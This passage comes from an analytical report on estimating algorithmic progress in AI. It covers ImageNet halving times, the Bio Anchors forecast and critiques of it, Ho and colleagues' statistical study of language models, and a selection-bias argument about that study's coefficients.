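| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
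| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The formula shows why the rate rises. Accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term, and neither can exceed 1, so the data term is a ceiling on accuracy however much compute the network gets. For a network trained only on ImageNet's images, the published coefficients put that ceiling at about 86% in 2012 and 88% in 2022. With 2012 methods, 60% accuracy takes slightly less compute than AlexNet used, while 84% takes roughly 450 million times as much. With 2022 methods, 84% takes only about 56 times AlexNet's compute. Raising the ceiling by two points saves an enormous amount of compute for targets close to it, but very little at 60%. Similarly, software looked so much more important at the 2015 level in Christiano's chess comparison because the old program could barely reach that level.

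A target of 88% is above the 2012 ceiling and almost level with the 2022 one. The compute required to reach it is infinite or extremely large, so a tiny change in a coefficient can change the halving time by a large factor.

Few real networks were available to correct the estimate. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, recent top networks reached about 87% without additional training data. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reports 88.4%, two points above the previous best, using 300 million extra unlabelled images. That result dates from November 2019, so only about three years of networks at that level existed when Erdil and Besiroglu published.

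A halving time of 0.67 months cannot describe real training. Suppose a network reached 88% in late 2019 using 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, matching the result three years later would take less than a million operations, but EfficientNet-b0 uses 390 million just to process one image.

Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that the estimates vary by around a factor of ten depends on this last row. From 60% to 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third. That is still a large difference for a long forecast, because rates of 2.9× and 4.7× a year lead to results that differ by a factor of about 120 after ten years.

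The choice of target does not seem to explain why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, although Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that it partly does. Near AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula gives a halving time of about 7.7 months. Hernandez and Brown got 16 months for the AlexNet target and 17 for the harder ResNet-50 target. The difference in method is a more likely cause, and chance may have contributed, since Erdil and Besiroglu's interval easily includes 16 months.

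Other studies also found that measured progress depends on the target, though not always in the same way. Grace found that improvement tended to be greater on logic problems that initially took longer to solve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the fixed-target method to recent language models and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year, depending on the performance level used as the target, but described the method as quite unreliable. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, compared training methods by how long they took to reach set targets on nine tasks. When they made every target 10% easier, the time their baseline method needed fell to about 5% of its earlier value for predicting which advertisements people click, but only to about 75% for language modelling. When they made the targets 12% easier, a method called Muon rose from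 sixth place to first.

### From one task to AI in general

For a given task and target, the method produces a clear number that other researchers can check, but the choice of task can bias the result. Hernandez and Brown picked tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where researchers agreed progress had been large. They expected similar rates on other tasks of that kind, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks, for example. Grace had warned in 2013 that estimates based on the problems people write about are likely to be optimistic, because those problems have good measures and fast progress.

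Progress on ImageNet carried over to other image tasks to some extent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews studies that tested the same networks on new images. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test by the original procedure, networks scored about 11 to 14% worse but kept their ranking. This is good evidence that the later networks were better classifiers. It is weaker evidence for a halving time, because estimating one requires an absolute target score, and absolute scores changed between sets of images.

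The choice of task can change a forecast by years. In the earlier invented example, the system arrives in 10 years at the ImageNet rate of 1.68× a year, but in about six and a half years at the rate of 4× a year from the three-year translation comparison.

Researchers have disagreed about which way to adjust the ImageNet figure. Hernandez and Brown thought it probably understated progress on the most ambitious systems of the time, partly because translation and games had improved faster. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast started from their 16-month figure. In a reply in *revisiting algorithmic progress*, the author expected slower progress towards AGI. The author called ImageNet "just a bad benchmark", chosen because old networks had scores on it, and said some of the gains came from fitting networks to its peculiarities. The author added that researchers can test an idea directly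 on ImageNet and see at once whether it helped, which they cannot do with AGI, and advised against forecasting timelines from point estimates that efficiency doubles around once a year.

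## Bio Anchors: a forecast that went wrong on this number

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated *Draft report on AI timelines*, a long forecast usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and her median was around 2050. Like Moravec, she compared the growth of computing power with an estimate drawn from biology. But she estimated the computation needed to train a mind instead of run one, and she included a separate term for algorithmic progress.

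### How the model worked

The model looks for the first year in which some project can afford the necessary training run:

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ requirement with 2020 methods / algorithmic gain since 2020

According to Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, Bio Anchors treats compute as a key bottleneck so that a measurable quantity can be used to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

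Yudkowsky said nobody knows the requirement, and Cotra did not claim to know it either. She made six estimates, each tied to something biological, and combined them into a weighted probability distribution. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and the highest from the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. One assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a network with roughly the brain's computing power and differ in how far ahead it must learn to plan. For comparison, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

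Each anchor also had its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit on the total compute that better methods could save. The yearly factors here are calculated from Cotra's halving times.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Yearly factor | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 1.22× | 100× |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 1.26× | 100× |
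| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1.26× | 1,000× |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1.41× | 1,000× |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 1.41× | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 1.41× | 100,000× |

The money and hardware terms were simpler. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years until 2040 and eventually level off at 1% of GDP, while the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. With these inputs, the model gave an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 2052 as the year the chance reaches 50%.

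### How Cotra chose the rate

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet, or 1.68× a year. She knew of one other attempt to measure such rates systematically, Grace's report on six domains. She mostly set it aside because it predated the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into compute saved. Paul Christiano, who knew Grace's results, thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

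Cotra then assumed slower progress, for two reasons. First, researchers can work directly on an ImageNet score because the test is simple and anyone can run it, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so the cost of training one falls only when improvements made for other purposes happen to carry over. Second, a transformative model might need several abilities at once, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving its total cost would then require progress on each. These adjustments produced the halving time of 2 to 3.5 years in the table, or roughly 30% a year.

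The argument is reasonable, and it resembles Grace's warning that people tend to measure progress where it is fastest, but it doesn't establish how large the adjustment should be. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction. She also warned that this was the one of the model's four main components she had "spent the least time thinking about".

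The source also reported faster rates, including about 4× a year for translation. That figure came from one pair of systems over only three years, so preferring the seven-year ImageNet series was defensible, although language turned out to be the better guide to where AI was going.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted an ImageNet halving time of 1.6 years. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090, four decades later than Cotra's, even though their algorithmic rate was faster. They expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, and estimated that the largest run in 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure by 2023. Cotra's forecast for the coming decade was much better than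 theirs, at least on spending.

### What the later checks found

Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's with a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research before it can do everything. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson still put the rate of algorithmic progress, before any help from AI, at about 30% a year.

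In February 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with figures that Epoch AI had since collected. Alexander applies the comparison to Cotra as well. Both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of computation, but neither had allowed for companies training their models for longer. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimated at about 3× a year (200% growth) in a statistical study of language models. According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7× a year, not the 3.6× that Cotra and Davidson had expected, and Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with the corrected numbers.

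Alexander's 3.6× needs care because it appears both as the old forecasts' total and as Epoch AI's estimate for physical compute alone. Crox gives a lower figure for the old total, about 2.5× a year, compared with a new total of about 12×.

The 2030 date also depends on an estimate of how much AI research AI systems could already automate. When Crox put only the faster growth into Davidson's model, full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in growth and for different scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence, so about half of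 the shift depends on a figure less certain than the growth rates.

Alexander attributes the miss on algorithms to the choice of task. He says matching AlexNet was an easy target, and that later research showed measured progress can be ten times faster on hard ones. He is evidently referring to Erdil and Besiroglu's research, but their factor of ten rests on the unreliable 88% target. Their formula gives about 2.9× a year even near AlexNet's accuracy, which is almost exactly the rate Alexander treats as correct, so the easy target is unlikely to explain the miss.

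### How many years the rate was worth

A simplified sum shows how much these differences matter. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, a little above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait is

12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

or 21.6 years at 3.6× a year and 11.7 years at 10.7×. Dividing 3.6 by the 1.3 for algorithms leaves 2.77× a year for physical compute. The algorithmic rate can then change by itself:

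| Assumption | Growth of effective compute | Years to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms at 1.3× a year, as forecast | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Algorithms at 1.68×, the ImageNet figure without slowing | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Algorithms at 3×, Epoch AI's figure | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI's figure for physical compute as well | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Of the ten-year error, 4.9 years come from the ImageNet figure itself, 3.6 from Cotra's decision to slow it, and 1.4 from physical compute. The split depends somewhat on the order of the corrections. If physical compute is corrected first, it accounts for 3.6 years, the ImageNet figure for 3.8 and the slowing for 2.6. In either order, the ImageNet figure added more error than the slowing, and algorithms account for well over half of the total. The translation figure of 4× a year, with Cotra's physical compute unchanged, would have given 11.5 years.

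In the actual models, growth slows over time. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 1.41× a year from spending, 1.32× from cheaper hardware and at most 1.41× from algorithms. Together these make at most about 2.6× a year, and less once spending reaches its ceiling. In Davidson's original settings, growth in physical compute falls to about 25% a year after 2029. A distance that takes 21.6 years at a steady 3.6× a year would therefore take longer in either model.

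Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress make a larger difference. For the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms could reduce the compute required by at most a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. At 1.3× a year they reduce it by about two and a half orders of magnitude in 21.6 years, so the limit has no effect in the simplified sum. At 1.68× a year they reach the limit in 13 years, and at 3× in just over six. Growth in spending and improvements in hardware must cover the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes 20.3 years at 2.77× a year, however fast algorithms improve.

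With the limit in place, correcting the rate brings the date forward by little more than a year. Alexander writes that fixing this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to present estimates, but in Cotra's report that seems to require removing the limit too. Similarly, Hadshar found that slowing the superforecasters' algorithmic halving time, as Cotra had slowed hers, did not significantly change the model's output.

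A limit of 1,000× now looks too low, but the evidence against it depends on how one measures progress. At 3× a year from 2020, progress would have passed that limit in 2026.

### The warnings people gave at the time

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate structure depended on one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist mainly criticized its use of Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper computing, and thought the whole result rested on it. Nostalgebraist mentioned only briefly that the report based its forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander now thinks that the main criticism was wrong and that the forecast of algorithmic progress was the model's weakest point.

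Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a more technical criticism two years after the report. Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and also objected to how the model represented it. The model used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single fixed values for the halving times for prices and algorithms. The resulting forecast therefore reflected uncertainty about brains but not about these rates.

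In the simplified sum, a forecaster who gives 1.3×, 1.68× and 3× a year equal chances and sets no limit on the total saving gets a one-in-three chance that the gap closes in about 13 years. That chance is zero if the rate is fixed at 1.3×. Cotra provided tools for changing the parameters, but according to Alexander, her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as what he now considers the current median. A later Epoch AI forecasting model uses probability distributions for both how well progress in vision carries over to transformative AI and the limit on total progress.

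Anyone who disagreed with Cotra's inputs could change them. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that at the time he replaced each parameter in her spreadsheet with a value he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the method. He suggested that if the same framework yields 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people may be starting with a date and looking for parameters that produce it. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he granted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

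A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised the same suspicion about the report itself, suggesting that if the algorithmic rate had been right, social pressure might have led Cotra to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the rate, since only one suitable study existed, and that even rounding it up would have left the forecast far too late. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a faster algorithmic rate. Evidently, a reasonable person could have shortened the model's timeline in several places. This shows only that motivated reasoning was possible, and Cotra's open warning about her least-studied component is some evidence against it.

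### A bound, an estimate or a mistake

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in 2021 against Yudkowsky's dialogue. Yudkowsky had objected that AGI would probably come by some route nobody yet knew, which would make estimates based on current methods irrelevant. Karnofsky answered that the report estimated when someone could afford one expensive route, without assuming that today's methods would be the ones to succeed. Someone may find a cheaper route before then, so he treated the date as a soft upper bound. On his blog, Cold Takes, he also argued, from fewer assumptions, that over the next century the world will probably go from having too little compute to run a human-sized model to having more than even cautious estimates require.

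Cotra recommended reading her probabilities as a rough central estimate, because she thought the chance of an unforeseen shortcut and the usual delays of real projects would about cancel out. Read that way, her forecast seems to have been too late. Underestimating algorithmic progress would not invalidate the forecast as an upper bound on the date, because faster progress only brings the date forward.

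"Seems" is necessary because AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote. The growth rates from 2020 to 2025 are data, but the 2030 date that makes 2050 look wrong comes from another model, and that date appeals to Alexander partly because it matches what people in the field now expect.

Yudkowsky replied that the bound holds only if the expensive route works at all, and he suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to human size would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Events since then have supported Karnofsky on this point. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, Alexander describes models going from failing to count to ten reliably to winning mathematics competitions within three years.

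Alexander partly defends the report, building on that record. Better hardware and better methods did combine into something like a single quantity, effective compute, and capabilities rose fairly smoothly with it. The choice of anchor mattered little, because the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out and the most plausible one was near the average. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026. His shorter timelines still looked better than Cotra's, because he had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something else.

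One critic accepted much less of this in a published reply. The critic argued that combining several rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. It fails when one guess has no connection to the quantity being estimated, and averaging that guess with others only hides the failure. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for most of the computation. The critic argued that if a method produces a number like that, its other numbers are suspect too, even when the extremes happen to cancel.

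This criticism of the anchors is fair, but it applies less to the algorithmic rate. Cotra based that rate on a real measurement of roughly the right kind of thing, and missed by a factor of 1.8 before her own adjustment and 2.3 after it. The critic considers errors of that size harmless in an ordinary estimate. They did harm here because the model compounds them every year, so an error of a factor of 2.3 grows to a factor of more than 4,000 in ten years.

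The critic also argued that there had been a paradigm shift. Since 2024 companies have trained models to reason at length before answering, and the critic credited this with much of the recent speed-up. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the same development a kink, too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant agreed with him, arguing that very long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

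Some of this disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who includes reasoning training will record a faster rate and keep the framework unchanged, while one who excludes it will find that capabilities grew faster than effective compute.

### Grading against a disputed rate

Alexander's verdict uses 3× a year as the true rate, but researchers disagree about that number. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, with post-training included. In the simplified sum, with Epoch AI's figure for physical compute, those rates would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about five to seven years. Starting from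 2020, that would have brought AGI between 2025 and 2027. But the rates come from only the last part of that period, and they describe how fast the compute needed to repeat a result falls, which may differ from how fast the frontier moves.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech raise a problem for giving the forecast any single grade. When an innovation saves more compute at larger scales, the same series of models can show exponential progress against one reference algorithm and none against another. For small models, they find total gains several orders of magnitude smaller than researchers had believed. On that view, the figure of 3× a year partly reflects growth in compute, and a forecaster who had known it in 2020 would still have needed to know how large training runs would become.

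## Language models from 2012 to 2023: estimating the rate statistically

The figure of 3× a year comes from a statistical study of language models. Ho and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2024 and presented a revised version at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year. Two members of the team, Erdil and Besiroglu, had earlier fitted a formula to published ImageNet results, and the team took the same approach to language models. The study covers only pre-training, the first large training run on text, and leaves out post-training and techniques such as asking a model to think step by step.

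### The data and the formula

Researchers have tested language models on the same few collections of text for many years. Ho and colleagues used Penn Treebank and two versions of WikiText. The score is perplexity, e^L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

They gathered results for about 400 models from some 200 papers, and did the testing themselves for 25 of the models. About 231 models had the score, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text that the formula requires. They then kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more. Most of these models were small. Of those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while GPT-3 used well over ten times the upper figure.

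The formula is the scaling law from the start of this report, with one addition. Parameters and training text both become more productive as the years pass:

L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, p is the yearly growth rate of efficiency in using parameters, and q is the corresponding rate for training data. Both are logarithmic rates, so if q = 0.9, training on a given amount of text is as effective as training on e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as much text was a year earlier. The formula omits E, the error that would remain in a perfect model, because the data used to fit the formula hardly constrain it.

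Multiplying out the exponents gives the version that a computer can fit:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

where a = αp and b = βq. The fit produces α, β, a and b, and the rates of progress are ratios of these: p = a/α and q = b/β. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the rate for compute is p + q.

With the coefficients in the conference version, p is −0.001/0.083, or about −0.01, and q is 0.038/0.030, or about 1.27. Their sum is 1.25 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of about 3.5× a year, or a halving time of 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues instead report 6.1 months, the median over many random resamples of the data.

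The split between these numbers is unreliable, although taken literally it means that methods became much better at using text and no better at using parameters. Across the resamples, a tends to be high when b is low, and neither is statistically significant by itself, but their sum is positive about 95% of the time. The formula also cannot distinguish better methods from better text, since a model trained on cleaner text looks like a model that learned more from each word.

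### Which interval to quote

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula. Some had separate constants for each benchmark, and some let the exponents change over time. They judged each version by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. Their preferred formula did well on this test, but so did several others that gave different halving times. The published intervals depend on the draft of the paper and the set of formulas used.

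| Version | Calculation | Central halving time | Interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Preprint | Ten best fits combined | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Conference | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Conference | Thirteen formulas combined | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (90%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

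The first row, rounded, is the "5 to 14 months" in the preprint's abstract, and the last row is the "2 to 22 months" in the conference abstract. The conference version gives the confidence level of that last interval as 95% in one passage but 90% in the abstract. The 90% figure seems to be right, since an appendix gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, for comparison with the preprint's 95% intervals.

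Ho and colleagues explain in an appendix why their estimates changed. They rechecked their data and corrected errors, which changed the central estimates, and they combined formulas differently, which widened the interval. The preprint used the ten best fits, which could include near-copies of one formula that differed only in a technical setting. The conference version used the best fit of each different formula, and estimates from different formulas vary more than estimates from near-copies. The new interval better describes what the data can support, but its fast end is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about such short halving times.

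The narrower range reached policymakers through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts. The report cites "a 2024 study" for the finding that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2 to 6× a year, and its reference list shows that the study is the conference version of Ho and colleagues' paper. But 2 to 6× matches the preprint's 4.5 to 14.3 months, while the conference version's headline interval converts to 1.4× to 133×. The report also uses the range as a projection to 2030, although Ho and colleagues warn that their results offer limited insight into future progress.

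In the earlier invented example, where the gap is seven orders of magnitude and training compute grows 3× a year, algorithmic progress of 2× a year gives a wait of 9 years, and 6× a year gives 5.6 years. Rates of 1.4× and 133× a year give waits of 11 and 2.7 years.

Other figures near 3× a year can make the estimate look better confirmed than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, lists two: a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3× a year based on the price of running models. The three figures measure different things, and the essay argues that they agree by coincidence. The price estimate concerns the cost of using a finished model, which falls when developers train small models on the output of large ones. The essay suggests that Amodei's guess may include some work that only keeps larger clusters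 of chips running efficiently, which would also appear in the growth of compute. This criticism of Amodei's guess is tentative, since the essay's author claims no experience training language models.

### Checks on the estimate

Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They picked a reference model and looked for later models that reached about the same perplexity with less compute, much as Hernandez and Brown had done with AlexNet. In the conference version, this gives halving times of 11.7 months with Megatron-LM as the reference model and 16.6 months with ALiBi, or about 2× and 1.7× a year. Both rates are slower than the headline rate. The preprint had used three reference models and found halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these results, because the answer depends on the reference model and compute is known for few later models.

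The estimate also depends on what counts as training data. Many older models were trained on the same small collection of text repeatedly, in some cases 100 to 1,000 times. Ho and colleagues count the text once, however often it is repeated. When they counted every repetition, the central halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0. Many papers did not state the number of repetitions, and when the team assumed a single reading in those cases, the result was 1.7 months, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to 20.2. (A negative halving time means that the requirement is rising.) They had good reason not to count repetitions, because reading a text for the hundredth time teaches a model very little. But if D counts the text only once, 6 × N × D understates the compute used by a model that reads its text 100 times by a factor of 100.

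Testing practices also changed over the period. By the study's main estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words lowered it by about 30% in one older model, equal to more than three years of progress at that rate. In another case, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to nearly four years of progress. Changes like these happen once, so they cannot produce a steady 10% a year, but they could exaggerate the improvement around the time they spread. To test part of this concern, Ho and colleagues refitted the formula using only models trained on the benchmark's own training text, about 85% of the total. The halving time was 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1.

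Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of what people want from AI. In an article by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Ho notes that the approach does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which replaced perplexity with a general capability score, later estimated progress among the most efficient models at around 9× a year.

### The 22,000-fold gain

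Ho and colleagues extended their trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. With a halving time of 7.5 months, the compute needed would halve 14.4 times in that period, so a 2014 method would have needed about 22,000 (2^14.4) times as much compute to match a 2023 method.

The total gain is far less certain than the rate, because nine years of compounding magnifies any error in the rate. The gain ranges from 28× at the slow end of the conference interval (22.5 months) to about 10^19× at the fast end (1.7 months). Nobody has directly observed a gain close to 22,000×. The study's data contain no gain of even 10,000×, though few people in 2014 could have trained a model large enough to show one. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for the 22,000× by experiment, and could explain less than 100× of it for small models.

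Ho and colleagues estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. (The rate they cite, a doubling every six months, gives only about 260,000-fold growth in nine years and a share of 56%.) They also used the Shapley method, which Erdil and Besiroglu had applied to ImageNet, to estimate how much each factor lowered perplexity. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to more compute and data and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. Improved efficiency accounts for 44% of the gain between a simple network from 2012 and a better one from 2016, but 7% of the gain between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

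The share more likely fell because companies began spending much more on compute around 2018 than because algorithmic progress slowed. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by estimating separate rates before and after various cutoff years. Progress seemed much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but other cutoffs made little difference, and there were too few data to detect a modest change.

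The formula can also estimate the value of one large invention. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer, introduced in 2017, lowers the loss by a fixed proportion. They estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6× at the scale of the largest models of the time, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 34.5×. That is nearly two years of progress at their overall rate. When they tried to measure progress without any Transformers, they lost half the data and the interval ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. They used published scaling laws instead of the formula to calculate the gain from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training text. The preprint put this gain at up to 4× for the largest models considered, and the revision lowered that to 1.6×.

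### Compute and the calendar rose together

The fit has to decide how much of each year's improvement came from larger models and how much from the passing of time. If every developer had followed the same schedule of growth, this would be impossible. Consider only the data term and take logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt

Suppose training text grows 2.7-fold a year, so that ln D rises by 1 a year, while ln L falls by 0.10 a year. One explanation is β = 0.04 and b = 0.06, which makes the rate of progress b/β = 1.5, or 4.5× a year. Another is β = 0.08 and b = 0.02, which makes the rate 0.25, or 1.3× a year. Both fit the data perfectly because β + b = 0.10 in each case.

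Researchers can separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of larger models only by using models that depart from the trend of growing size over time, such as a small model published late or an unusually large one published early. The estimate therefore depends on comparing models of different sizes from about the same time.

The choice of formula also makes the estimate ambiguous. The preferred formula assumes that better methods multiply effective compute by the same amount at every scale, but formulas in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time predict the left-out models about equally well. Under those formulas, some inventions are worth more to larger models, so growth in compute can be mistaken for a series of new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and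 invent nothing else until 2025, while their models keep growing. If the Transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the method records an extra tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 1.4× a year.

### Hidden differences between laboratories

Comparing models from the same year would be safe if all developers used equally good methods that year. The formula assumes they did, because in it efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill points out in the 2025 note on selection bias that this is hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had the same algorithms in 2025.

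Whitfill adds a term for the differences. Let ε measure how much better a laboratory uses its data than the trend for that year would suggest. To keep the algebra short, assume also that the model is so large that only data limits it, and that no error would remain with unlimited data. Then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε

Outsiders cannot observe ε, so the published formula leaves it out. This omission can bias the estimate because ε is probably related to the amount of data a laboratory uses. Laboratories choose how much data and compute to use, probably after seeing in small experiments how good their methods are.

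Dataset size and engineering skill could be positively or negatively correlated. If the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, their models do better because of both data and skill, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and since the rate of progress is b/β, the estimated rate is too low.

Alternatively, a laboratory with excellent methods may choose to use less data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's algorithms are so good that it can beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset. If Anthropic cares only about staying ahead, it has no reason to use more data. Large datasets are then correlated with weaker methods, which makes data look less useful than it is. The estimate of β is therefore too low, and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

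Whitfill proves that the error in the rate always has the opposite sign to the correlation between hidden skill and data. The proof assumes that datasets grew over time, that data helps, that algorithms improved and that the correlation is not too strongly negative. Rearranging its results gives a convenient formula:

measured rate = (true rate + g) × (true β / estimated β) − g

where g is the yearly growth of ln D. The formula reflects the problem in the last subsection. The fit must explain the same total fall in loss each year, so whatever it wrongly credits to data it takes away from time, and the reverse. Errors in β and b therefore push the ratio in the same direction.

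For example, if the true rate is 0.45 and g is 1, the measured rate is 1.45/1.25 − 1, or 0.16, when the estimate of β is 25% too high, and 1.45/0.75 − 1, or 0.93, when it is 25% too low.

Whitfill got almost the same numbers from a simulation. It used the study's real dataset sizes and publication years but artificial losses, with β set to 0.37 and a true rate of 45% a year, about half of what the study had found. Hidden skill varied at random, with a chosen correlation to the amount of data. Over 1,000 runs for each setting, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5% a year, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%.

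These percentages are logarithmic rates. The true rate corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, and the two measured rates to about 50 months and 9 months. A researcher could therefore get an estimate very close to the preprint's 8.4 months from data in which true progress was half as fast. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes seriously, since they depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ in skill.

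### A coefficient of 0.04 against 0.37

The simulation does not show which way the real estimate is biased. For evidence, Whitfill compares two estimates of β. Researchers who trained many models with the same method, varying only their size and data, found β to be about 0.37. Hidden skill cannot distort their estimate because it is the same in every run. Ho and colleagues, using models from many laboratories, found about 0.04. If β should be 0.37 and b is right, their study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

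The 0.04 comes from the preprint. In the conference version it is 0.030, which would make the ratio about twelve.

A ninefold correction would greatly change forecasts. It would reduce the preprint's rate for data efficiency from 0.9 a year to about 0.1, which is equivalent to 1.1× a year, or a halving time of around seven years. The wait in the invented example would be 13.5 years.

However, this correction changes β but not b, even though the two change together in Whitfill's own algebra. Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets grew about 2.5-fold a year, which makes g about 0.92. With a measured rate of 0.9, an estimated β of 0.04 and a true β of 0.37, the formula above gives a true rate of about −0.7, which would mean that the efficiency of methods halved every year. Since that is absurd, selection bias cannot explain most of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37, at least in the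 simplified model.

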